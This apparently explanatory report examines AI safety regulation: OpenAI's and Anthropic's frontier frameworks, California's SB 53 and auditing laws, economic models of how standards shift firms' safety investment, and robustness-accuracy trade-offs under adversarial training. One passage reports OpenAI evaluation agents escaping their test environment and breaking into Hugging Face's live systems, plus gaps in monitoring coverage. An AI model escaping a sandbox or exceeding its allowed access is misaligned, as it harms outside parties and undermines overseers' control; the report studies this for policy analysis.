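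Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update made a model materially more capable. In February 2026 it released an update that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations covered the update, then added that it had run more. As with New York's hiring law, the company decided whether the rule applied, and outsiders had little evidence for checking that decision.

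### How much does OpenAI's framework commit it to?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the framework's provisions by how strongly each one pushes OpenAI's decision-makers towards an action, from "demand" down to weaker categories such as "request", "encourage" and "allow". It concludes that the framework requests evaluations of a small minority of AI risks and does not demand any evaluations.

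Their best evidence is that the chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its recommendations and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse his decisions, but when Coggins and colleagues wrote, he also helped to lead the board committee that oversees them. An executive who wanted to release a risky model could therefore overrule his safety advisers without breaking the framework.

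The claim that the framework demands nothing is weaker. It rests partly on the framework being materially "nothing more than a PDF file", and by that test no written policy could demand anything. Coggins and colleagues also infer that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capability for severe harm, because it removed that rating from the framework. Removing the rating allows such releases without extra safeguards, which is weaker than encouraging them. They wrote before SB 53 took effect and studied the document rather than OpenAI's conduct.

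OpenAI's conduct in summer 2026 is better evidence of compliance in substance. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into live systems at another company, Hugging Face. A few weeks later, OpenAI found early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the framework's top rating. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned training run. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored.

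A company interested only in paperwork would not have made those sacrifices. But they can't all be credited to the framework, because a developer whose agents had just broken into another company would have had good reason to slow down anyway. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some of Astra's training continue under stricter controls while it moved the rest to more secure systems. In September, the company confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

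The break-in is a rare case in which an AI developer's internal work harmed an outsider. OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and testing run that used tools. This gap in its precautions doesn't show that following the framework caused the break-in, or that the safeguards disputed in February would have prevented it.

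In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) cite the incident while arguing more broadly that companies can complete every safety process and still produce a disaster. They compare AI developers with the organisations behind the *Challenger* shuttle explosion, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that in each case people grew used to warning signs because nothing terrible had happened yet. The comparison explains how a safety process can give false comfort. But the researchers chose well-documented disasters, and they accept that such cases can't show how often growing used to warning signs ends in failure.

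Safeguards that a company does build can also cause problems. OpenAI added an automated monitor to GPT-5.3-Codex to catch dangerous cybersecurity requests. On a deliberately difficult test set, about three-quarters of the model responses it flagged were false alarms, according to figures in the system card. OpenAI warns there that false alarms will sometimes block low-risk work, and that they add to the review backlog, which can delay the detection of real attackers. A framework's requirement could therefore plausibly cause harm as well as prevent it. The card doesn't include the number of real users the monitor blocked or attackers it stopped, so it is unknown whether the monitor does more harm than good.

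### Do companies promise less once promises are enforceable?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their frameworks. The threat of penalties might lead companies to do this, but not all of the dates and company explanations suggest that the law was the reason.

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. It dropped that limit in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

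The first of these changes is smaller than it sounds, because a dangerous model with excellent safeguards could pass under either version. The 2023 limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the 2025 ratings describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. But OpenAI did replace a fixed ceiling with a test of whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more room for judgement.

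Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that a competitor's unsafe release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could help.

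The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks under the framework. The company said persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as restrictions on using its products for political campaigning. More generally, it said that stronger models would need safeguards planned further ahead, and that more frequent releases called for tests it could run quickly. OpenAI made the revision before California enacted SB 53, so that law's penalties can't simply explain the changes.

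Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also revised the Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its central promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds.

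The reasons Gallagher quotes for dropping that promise are about competition and testing, not liability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

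Karnofsky's remark describes how a strict promise can make people less safe. If finding a dangerous capability forces a company to stop while its rivals continue, the company has a strong reason not to find it. A looser promise with honest testing could then protect people better than a strict one with biased testing. OpenAI had a similar incentive in February, because finding long-range autonomy would have required safeguards that it hadn't finished building. Nobody has shown that this pressure changed a test result at either company.

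OpenAI now has two documents as well. In May 2026 it published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that deals with legal duties in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework still covers its wider approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001 and NIST's AI RMF among the standards that inform OpenAI's approach, so a document written for regulators now draws on voluntary guidance.

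Keeping a separate legal document is reasonable if regulators ask specific questions, but it may make the company's more ambitious promises harder to enforce. The public loses only if the company would otherwise have left those promises in an enforceable document, or if fear of penalties leads it to drop a precaution it would otherwise have taken. Neither company faced penalties under SB 53 for breaking its framework before the law took effect, so even a legal document that promises little may add some protection. The revisions show that companies are limiting what they promise, but they don't prove that the companies have become less careful.

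### Who checks the companies?

Outside auditors are the obvious alternative if companies can't be trusted to judge themselves. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom argued that recent incidents had reinforced the need for "meaningful safeguards". Illinois had already passed a more direct law in July, requiring major frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year.

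New York's Local Law 144 already required independent auditors, but employers decided whether they needed one and could often get away with hiding the result. A registry can help a company find a competent auditor and discourage conflicts of interest, but New York's experience suggests that it won't by itself make anyone hire an auditor or publish bad results. An annual requirement like the one in Illinois does make the developers it covers hire an auditor.

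An audit's usefulness also depends on the standard it checks against. Gallagher supports independent auditing but thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, sees an advantage in laws that leave the details open, because AI is changing too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write the technical rules, but wants an independent expert body overseen by the government to write them, as in US accounting.

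Some auditors are now getting closer to the systems themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot that brings four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, into the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on site, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The groups are more like California's workplace inspectors, who could look at the machines, than the certifiers who checked chemical companies' management systems. Unlike these groups, however, the inspectors didn't need an invitation and could issue fines.

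## Can a safety standard make firms invest less in safety?

An auditor can check whether a firm meets a standard, but not how much the firm would have spent on safety without it. Economists study that question using models in which each firm does whatever earns it the most. In these models, a standard can reduce safety work by ending a firm's liability once it complies, by drawing its staff towards work that earns credit, or by letting it leave the work to another firm. The models don't prove that any AI company has behaved this way, but they help identify rules that would give a company reason to do so.

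### When the minimum becomes the maximum

Suppose an AI developer already meets a recognised standard and is considering one more precaution. The precaution would cost $3 million and remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $800 million of damage to other people, so it would prevent $8 million of expected harm. A developer that had to pay for the damage would buy the precaution, because its expected savings exceed its cost. But if the law gave a full safe harbor from liability to any developer that met the standard, the precaution would save the developer nothing, and a developer that cared only about profit would skip it.

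Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analyzes a more general case. Firms differ in how much harm they could do. Each firm knows its own risk, but the regulator knows only how risk is distributed across firms, so it has to set one standard for everyone. If that standard is the only rule, the best level is the one that suits a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on safety, more dangerous firms spend too little, and no firm exceeds the standard. If firms must also pay for the harm they cause, the more dangerous ones exceed the standard because the extra care saves them more in expected damages than it costs. A full safe harbor removes that incentive for the firms whose extra care is most valuable.

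Shavell also finds that a regulator can usually set a lower standard when firms are liable as well, because liability makes up some of the difference. That matters for guidance like the AI RMF, which NIST wrote for a legal system in which people can still sue. A standard that works well alongside lawsuits may be too low to replace them, so a legislature that gives firms a full safe harbor for meeting it should probably also raise it.

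A safe harbor removes only the protection that liability was providing. If injured people would recover their losses less than 37.5% of the time, the developer in the example expects to pay less than $3 million and skips the precaution even without a safe harbor. A start-up with $200 million in assets also skips it, because the start-up can't lose more than it has, so the precaution saves it at most $2 million on average. In Shavell's model, liability adds nothing to the standard when lawsuits are rare enough or firms are poor enough. If victims of AI errors are as unlikely to sue as injured patients are, a safe harbor might even improve safety by giving careless firms a reason to meet the standard.

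The usual argument for shielding firms from liability is that fear of lawsuits can also keep useful products off the market. The US Supreme Court has accepted a version of this argument for some medical devices, though not for drugs. But a federal agency reviews those devices before anyone sells them, while the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would rely mostly on the developer's own documents. The bill would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A merely careless developer could therefore be shielded by a standard it had largely written itself. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass, and in May the state senate sent it back to committee.

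Other designs would keep more of the incentive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a shield against lawsuits over users' misuse of a model, and suggests it could cover only harms below a certain size, such as property damage under $500 million. If the $800 million accident in the example came from misuse, the developer would still be liable and would still buy the precaution. But weaker protection may attract fewer firms.

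*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead proposes reducing penalties for developers that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and fix them. This would give developers a reason to keep looking for violations after they have met the minimum. The Texas defense works in a similar way and leaves the threat of private lawsuits in place, so it is unlikely to make developers treat NIST's guidance as a maximum.

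Detailed rules can have a similar effect even without a safe harbor. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warns that under such rules, developers lack incentives to devise safety practices beyond those specified. It proposes that each developer instead make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe. The developer is then responsible for working out which precautions are adequate. The regulator needs more time and expertise to judge that argument than to check whether someone followed a rule.

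### Rewarding the work that is easy to measure

A standard can also change how a firm's safety staff spend their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach what the test covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents could be right even if the test is a perfectly accurate measure of what it covers.

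Their clearest example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. His attention is limited, and a job done with no care is worth nothing to her. If she pays any bonus for speed, he puts all his attention into speed. If she pays a fixed price, he has no reason to favour either speed or care and is willing to divide his attention as she asks, so the best contract has no bonus.

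The model doesn't always lead to such an extreme answer. When someone can measure one task perfectly and another not at all, the best reward for an extra hour of the measured task is

reward = m − (d × u)

where m is the value of that hour, u is the value of an hour of the unmeasured task, and d is how many hours of unmeasured work each measured hour displaces. (Holmstrom and Milgrom's full formula also allows for measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk.)

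Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of running standard safety tests prevents $50 of harm and an hour of searching for unexpected failures prevents $80. If each additional hour of standard testing displaces half an hour of searching, the best reward for that hour is $50 − $40, or $10. If it displaces 45 minutes, the best reward is $50 − $60, or −$10, and a regulator would do better to discourage additional standard tests, even though each one is useful. But if the standard tests help engineers see where to search, and firms do more searching as they do more standard testing, the best reward is more than $50.

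A framework that gives credit for documents and test scores could therefore make a system less safe even if every requirement in it is useful. The four-hour antibiotic target may have had this effect in the hospitals that tried hardest to meet it. How much safety an AI company would lose depends on whether the same people do the work that earns credit and the safety work that doesn't. A company can hire more staff to write reports, but it can't quickly hire more of the few researchers who know how its newest model fails.

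Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another the tasks that are hard to measure. For an AI company, that would mean a separate compliance team. The team might become merely symbolic, like the offices many employers set up after the Civil Rights Act, but it would at least protect the researchers' time. Removing the rewards is riskier. The fixed price works for the builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because they assume that people will do some work without a bonus, and a company racing its competitors may not do much unrewarded safety work.

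### When one firm leaves safety to another

Many AI products pass through two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model and a deployer adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both of them. The events happen in this order:

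1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make its model, or walks away.
4. The deployer decides how much safety to add, or walks away.
5. The firms share the revenue from the finished product. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and customers pay more for a safer product. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Setting all the cost and revenue constants to 1 and fixing an equal split gives

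developer's payoff = ½s − d²

deployer's payoff = ½s − (s − d)²

where d is the safety of the developer's model and s is the safety of the finished product.

The deployer moves last, so we work out its choice first. It earns 0.5 in revenue per unit of safety it adds. The cost per unit of adding slightly more is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops after adding 0.25, however much the developer provided. The developer therefore knows that all the safety it provides will reach the finished product. It faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25, which brings the product's safety to 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

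Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.38, which is below its current level of 0.50. If the developer invests nothing, the deployer would choose 0.25 without the rule, but now has to reach 0.38 by itself. That costs it 0.1444 out of revenue of 0.19, leaving about 0.046, which is still better than walking away. The developer also receives 0.19 and has no costs, so it earns slightly more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

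Without the floor, the developer would have lost money by doing this. The product would have reached only 0.25 and earned the developer 0.125. The floor protects the developer from the consequences of its neglect, at the deployer's expense.

In this example, floors below 0.375 change nothing and floors between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety. A floor of 0.50 or more can't reduce safety, because the product has to be at least as safe as before. A floor is "weak" if it is below the safety level the firms would have chosen without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this shape, whenever a fixed split gives both firms some of the revenue, there is a weak floor on the deployer that reduces safety.

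The theorem does not give the size of the harm, which can be small. If the developer receives only a tenth of the revenue, only floors between 0.475 and 0.50 reduce safety, and they reduce it by at most 5%. The paper's worked example uses a floor of 0.49 and lets the firms renegotiate the revenue split. The developer's share rises from half to about 88% and the deployer's profit disappears, but safety falls by only 0.01.

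### When floors help both firms

The same model also contains a strong argument for regulation. The table applies its formulas to several combinations of floors, keeping the equal split.

| Floors | Developer's model | Finished product | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| Developer 0.25, deployer 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
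| Developer 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Deployer 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer 0.50, deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With safety floors of 0.50 for the developer and 1 for the deployer, the product is twice as safe as it was without regulation, and both firms earn more. The developer spends 0.25 to bring safety to 0.50, and the deployer spends another 0.25 to raise it to 1. The product brings in revenue of 1, so each firm receives 0.50 and keeps 0.25 after costs.

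Firms can profit from being forced to do safety work they could have done voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the extra revenue. Each therefore does too little even for their joint profit. They could promise each other to do more, but once the developer had invested 0.50, the deployer could break its promise by stopping at 0.75 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer would be left with 0.125, which is less than it earned with no agreement. Because it expects this, it doesn't invest. If the deployer can't escape a safety floor, the developer can rely on its promise.

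Laufer and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed split that gives both firms a share, floors slightly above what each would choose alone raise both firms' profits as well as safety. They suggest that this may help explain why technology companies sometimes call for regulation. This is plausible, but a large company might also welcome a rule because smaller rivals would struggle to afford compliance.

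The table also suggests a simple fix for a weak deployer floor. Requiring the developer to provide at least the 0.25 it was already providing stops it from cutting its contribution and restores the original outcome. A strict floor on the deployer alone achieves a safety level of 1, but the developer then contributes just enough to keep the deployer in business and takes all the profit. A real deployer might stop using AI rather than accept that arrangement.

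### Does the result survive other assumptions?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar supply chain and finds that floors on either the developer or the firms that buy from it never lower total investment in safety. One developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. The developer and the firms can all pay for additional safety training, which makes accidents rarer but with diminishing returns. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues simplified costs and did not model competition and bargaining directly.

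The costs determine how a deployer responds to a less safe model. Laufer and colleagues' deployer adds 0.25 to safety however safe the model already is, so any cut by the developer makes the product less safe by the same amount unless a floor prevents this. Tsoy's deployers aim for a total level of safety, so they do more when the developer does less, with or without a floor. A weak floor therefore doesn't give the developer a new way to shift safety work onto them.

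The timing of the bargain probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms fix their shares before the developer invests. In Tsoy's, they negotiate the fee afterwards, so a developer with a less safe model is paid less. A deployer that tests a model before agreeing on a price is closer to Tsoy's case, while one with a long contract whose supplier can change the model partway through is closer to Laufer and colleagues'. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks.

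Treating safety as a single number makes the two firms' work interchangeable, which it often isn't. A hospital can restrict what its staff ask a chatbot to do, but it can't stop thieves from stealing the model from the developer's servers, so the developer can't leave that job to the hospital. Laufer and colleagues also extend their model to include performance as well as safety, and solve nearly 50,000 versions of it by computer. Weak floors aimed mainly at the deployer still backfire in some of them. In one set of results, regulating only the deployer leads the developer to work on performance alone and leave safety to the deployer.

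Both papers also assume that regulators enforce the floors perfectly. If the deployer ignores the floor of 0.38, a developer that has invested nothing ends up with a product at 0.25 and a payoff of 0.125, so it gains from cutting its investment only if it is more than about 96% sure that the deployer will comply. For a floor of 0.49, the figure is about 52%. Patchy enforcement makes the developer less likely to cut its investment, but the result is worse if it cuts anyway and the deployer breaks the rule. Some models treat enforcement as a choice. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), for example, punishing a developer lowers a regulator's payoff. New York's experience with its hiring law suggests that a developer would be unwise to count on every deployer complying.

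In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer is not liable for accidents and loses only revenue when the product is less safe. If it also had to pay damages of 0.1 for each unit by which the finished product fell short of a safety level of 1, then without a floor it would invest 0.30 and the product's safety would rise to 0.55. The developer would no longer cut its investment in response to a floor of 0.38, but it would for floors between 0.40 and 0.55. Liability makes the product safer here but doesn't remove the problem, because the developer still benefits from having someone else do the safety work.

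Moving existing liability from deployers to the developer changes nothing in Tsoy's model, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees. New liability increases investment in safety if safety work can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces the profits that pay for safety work.

### Which laws put the duty on deployers?

Few existing AI laws closely match the harmful case. New York City's hiring law and Montana's rule for critical infrastructure put their main duties on deployers, but both require a process rather than a minimum level of safety. A required process doesn't assure developers that deployers will bring the product up to a given level of safety, so developers have less reason to cut back. The recent frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois put their duties on developers instead.

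The EU's AI Act comes closer. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's general-purpose model is a deployer in Laufer and colleagues' sense, but the act treats it as the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027 its product must be appropriately accurate and robust. Most makers of general-purpose models have duties that mainly concern documentation and copyright. Only the makers of the most powerful models, those that pose "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce those risks. The act therefore resembles a pair of floors for these models, but looks more like a floor on the deployer alone for the rest.

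Whether that floor is weak depends largely on the harmonised standards that define "appropriate". If the standards require less than the makers of hiring tools already achieve, and those companies would otherwise let any decline in the underlying model carry through to their tools, the model's developers could have a reason to invest less in safety.

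## Does requiring robustness cost accuracy, privacy or fairness?

A required property can also make a system worse at its ordinary job. Researchers have measured this effect most thoroughly for adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone has altered its inputs to mislead it. The loss is usually in clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### How adversarial training works

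An image classifier may label a photo of a dog correctly, then call it a truck after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The most successful defence is adversarial training, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain. The training software first searches for the small change to each training image that increases the model's error the most. It then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the altered image, and repeats both steps many times. If L is the model's error on an image x, the two kinds of training have these goals:

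ordinary training: minimise the average of L(x)

adversarial training: minimise the average of the largest L(x + δ), over all changes δ within a limit ε

The developer has to choose how much the attacker can change the input. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, and lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The training may need more data than usual, and it takes longer because the software has to find new changes at every step.

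Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which models train on difficult images, improved accuracy on clean images when they had few training images, especially of handwritten digits. As they added more training images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained models did worse on clean images than ordinary models.

### Why robustness can lower accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy with an invented task that has two classes, here called dogs and cats. Each animal has one strong clue, which points to the right class 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each barely better than a coin toss.

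Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each averaging 0.03 for dogs and −0.03 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. A single clue is nearly useless, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero about 99.9% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way will rely on that mean because it is more accurate than the strong clue.

Suppose an attacker can shift every clue by up to 0.06. The strong clue is always +1 or −1, so the shift can't change its sign. But the attacker can make a dog's weak clues average −0.03, as a cat's normally do, and the model that relied on them is then right about 0.1% of the time. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Making the model robust therefore lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs by about five points.

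Combining the clues more cleverly doesn't avoid the problem. An attacked dog with a correct strong clue looks the same to the model as an ordinary cat with a wrong one. Those cats are 5% of all cats, so a model with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them as dogs. It will therefore recognise at most a fifth of those attacked dogs. Since they make up 95% of all attacked dogs, the model's accuracy under attack can't exceed 19%. For a model with 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict comes from the task itself.

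### Is the trade-off inevitable?

The invented task proves that the trade-off can exist, but real photographs may be different. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images from different categories are in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different categories differed by 0.212, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes an image by 0.031. After they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, the gap in all four datasets was at least three times the size of the usual attack.

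If the gap between dogs and cats is more than twice the size of the attack, an attacked dog is still closer to the other dogs than to any cat. A classifier that always chose the nearest category would then be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The invented task has no such gap, because its weak clues are so noisy that the two classes overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

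Their proof doesn't tell developers how to build the perfect classifier, because that would require knowing where every possible dog and cat image lies. The networks they trained still showed the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scored 93.8% on clean images and 0% under attack, while the most robust one scored 84.5% on clean images and 48.6% under attack. But another network, which was adversarially trained, classified 99.8% of its training images correctly and only 83.5% of new ones, which suggests that it had fit its training examples too closely. Dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped. On photos of house numbers, one robust network with dropout came within 1.5 points of the ordinary network's clean accuracy.

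Later papers propose different ways to close the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) stresses how much training data robust classifiers need. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that models should rely on the causes of an outcome rather than its correlates.

The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfect classifier may exist for some datasets, but note that current models might still rely on fragile clues. For someone writing a requirement, the loss of accuracy that matters is the one developers face with current methods.

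### How large is the loss?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with that of ordinary models. Papers on robust training usually leave out this comparison, so a reader who sees that a robust model scores 84% can't tell whether it lost two points or ten. The table shows the robust models' average loss in percentage points.

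| Test | Robust models | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against a matched design | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each colour value | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that model may also have a better design or more training data. The matched comparison is fairer, but for 94 of the 184 models he could match, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version of the same design, so he used a related one. The substitute for one popular network is considerably smaller, which may make the loss look too small. On CIFAR-100, the average loss is lower without the substitutes,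 though only ten models remain.

Even the exact matches don't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training, since the scores for the ordinary models come from different papers with different training recipes. But they make it hard to argue that the loss is trivial. Only two of all the matched models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

The accuracy lost to robustness has been shrinking. Robust ImageNet models averaged 62.6% accuracy on unaltered images in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024, the year of the newest models on the leaderboard. On the CIFAR-10 test that limits the change to each colour value, the robust model that came closest to the best ordinary model was 4.3 points behind. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

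### How common do attacks have to be?

A robust model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs and fewer on attacked ones, so the better choice depends partly on how often anyone attacks. If g is the clean accuracy the robust model gives up, and a is the accuracy it gains on attacked inputs, both models make the same number of errors when

attacked share of inputs = g / (g + a)

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary model scores 99.5% on clean images, so g is 5.9 points. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, as Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network did, a is 75.28 points and the break-even share is about 7.3%.

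| Attacked images per 1,000 | Errors by the ordinary model | Errors by the robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 64 |
| 20 | 25 | 68 |
| 73 | 78 | 77 |
| 100 | 105 | 82 |

A rule that forces a company to use the robust model adds about 43 errors per 1,000 images if attackers alter 20 of them, but prevents about 22 if they alter 100.

The break-even share depends heavily on which ordinary model the company would otherwise use. A company that can't use the best one might choose a model with 96.0% clean accuracy, the median of Bunzel's matched scores for this test. The robust model would then give up only 2.4 points, and the break-even share would drop to about 3.1%. However, the leaderboard tests each model with a strong set of attacks, and real attackers may know less about the model. If the ordinary model withstands some of their attempts, the robust model has less of an advantage and the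 break-even share rises.

Few systems face attacks on close to 7% of their inputs. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which will mostly encounter regular street signs. A fraud detector is likely to face more attacks because people can make money by fooling it. The share of attacks can also depend on the defence, since people tend to stop trying attacks that don't work. A company that sees few attacks on its robust model may therefore be wrong to think it can safely switch to an ordinary one.

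### When some errors are worse than others

Counting errors is enough only if they all do the same harm. If a mistake on an attacked input is k times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary one, the formula becomes

attacked share of inputs = g / (g + k × a)

When a camera controls the door to a secure laboratory, an ordinary error makes an employee scan her face again, but an error caused by an attack may let in an intruder. If the error caused by an attack is 100 times as harmful, the break-even share of attacks falls from 7.3% to about 0.08%, or roughly one in 1,300 attempts. The loss of accuracy would then be justified even if attacks were rare.

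The opposite can happen in a hospital. Suppose the main threat to a diagnostic tool is people who alter their own scans to claim insurance money, while its ordinary mistakes delay treatment for people who are really ill. If an attacked error is only a tenth as harmful as an ordinary one, the robust model does less harm only when more than about 44% of scans are fraudulent. (These weights are invented, and the accuracy figures still come from CIFAR-10, so neither example describes a real product.)

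Ordinary errors also differ in how much harm they do. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could score about as well by telling everyone they were healthy. A false alarm leads to worry and another examination, whereas a missed melanoma can leave a patient untreated.

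A robust model's 59 additional errors per 1,000 clean images could therefore do little harm or a great deal, depending on how many are missed cancers rather than false alarms. If a missed cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms, ten missed cancers and 49 false alarms do as much harm as 549 false alarms, compared with 59 if every error is a false alarm. Averages like Bunzel's don't show which kind of error a model makes, so a company would have to measure this on its own patients before deciding.

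### What does the law mean by robustness?

None of this shows that the EU's AI Act requires companies to make a bad tradeoff. Article 15 requires only "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness, so a provider whose system faces few attacks can argue that high accuracy on unaltered inputs and modest resistance to attack are appropriate for the system's purpose.

The act also uses "robustness" differently from most of the research above. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the article's robustness paragraph as covering unintentional problems, such as errors and faults, and its cybersecurity paragraph as covering deliberate attacks. On that reading, the losses in Bunzel's table could result from meeting the cybersecurity requirement, but they provide little evidence about the losses from making a system cope with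 a dirty camera lens.

Accuracy and resistance to ordinary data problems often improve together. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared models that combine several kinds of data, such as sound and images, and found that the models that were more accurate on clean data tended to stay ahead when the data were imperfect. Several of the best models lost accuracy faster as the data got worse, so their lead on imperfect data was partly due to their higher starting accuracy. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) reports that accuracy tends to go together with resistance to wrongly labelled training data, but that resistance to attacks is likely to reduce accuracy when the training set is large.

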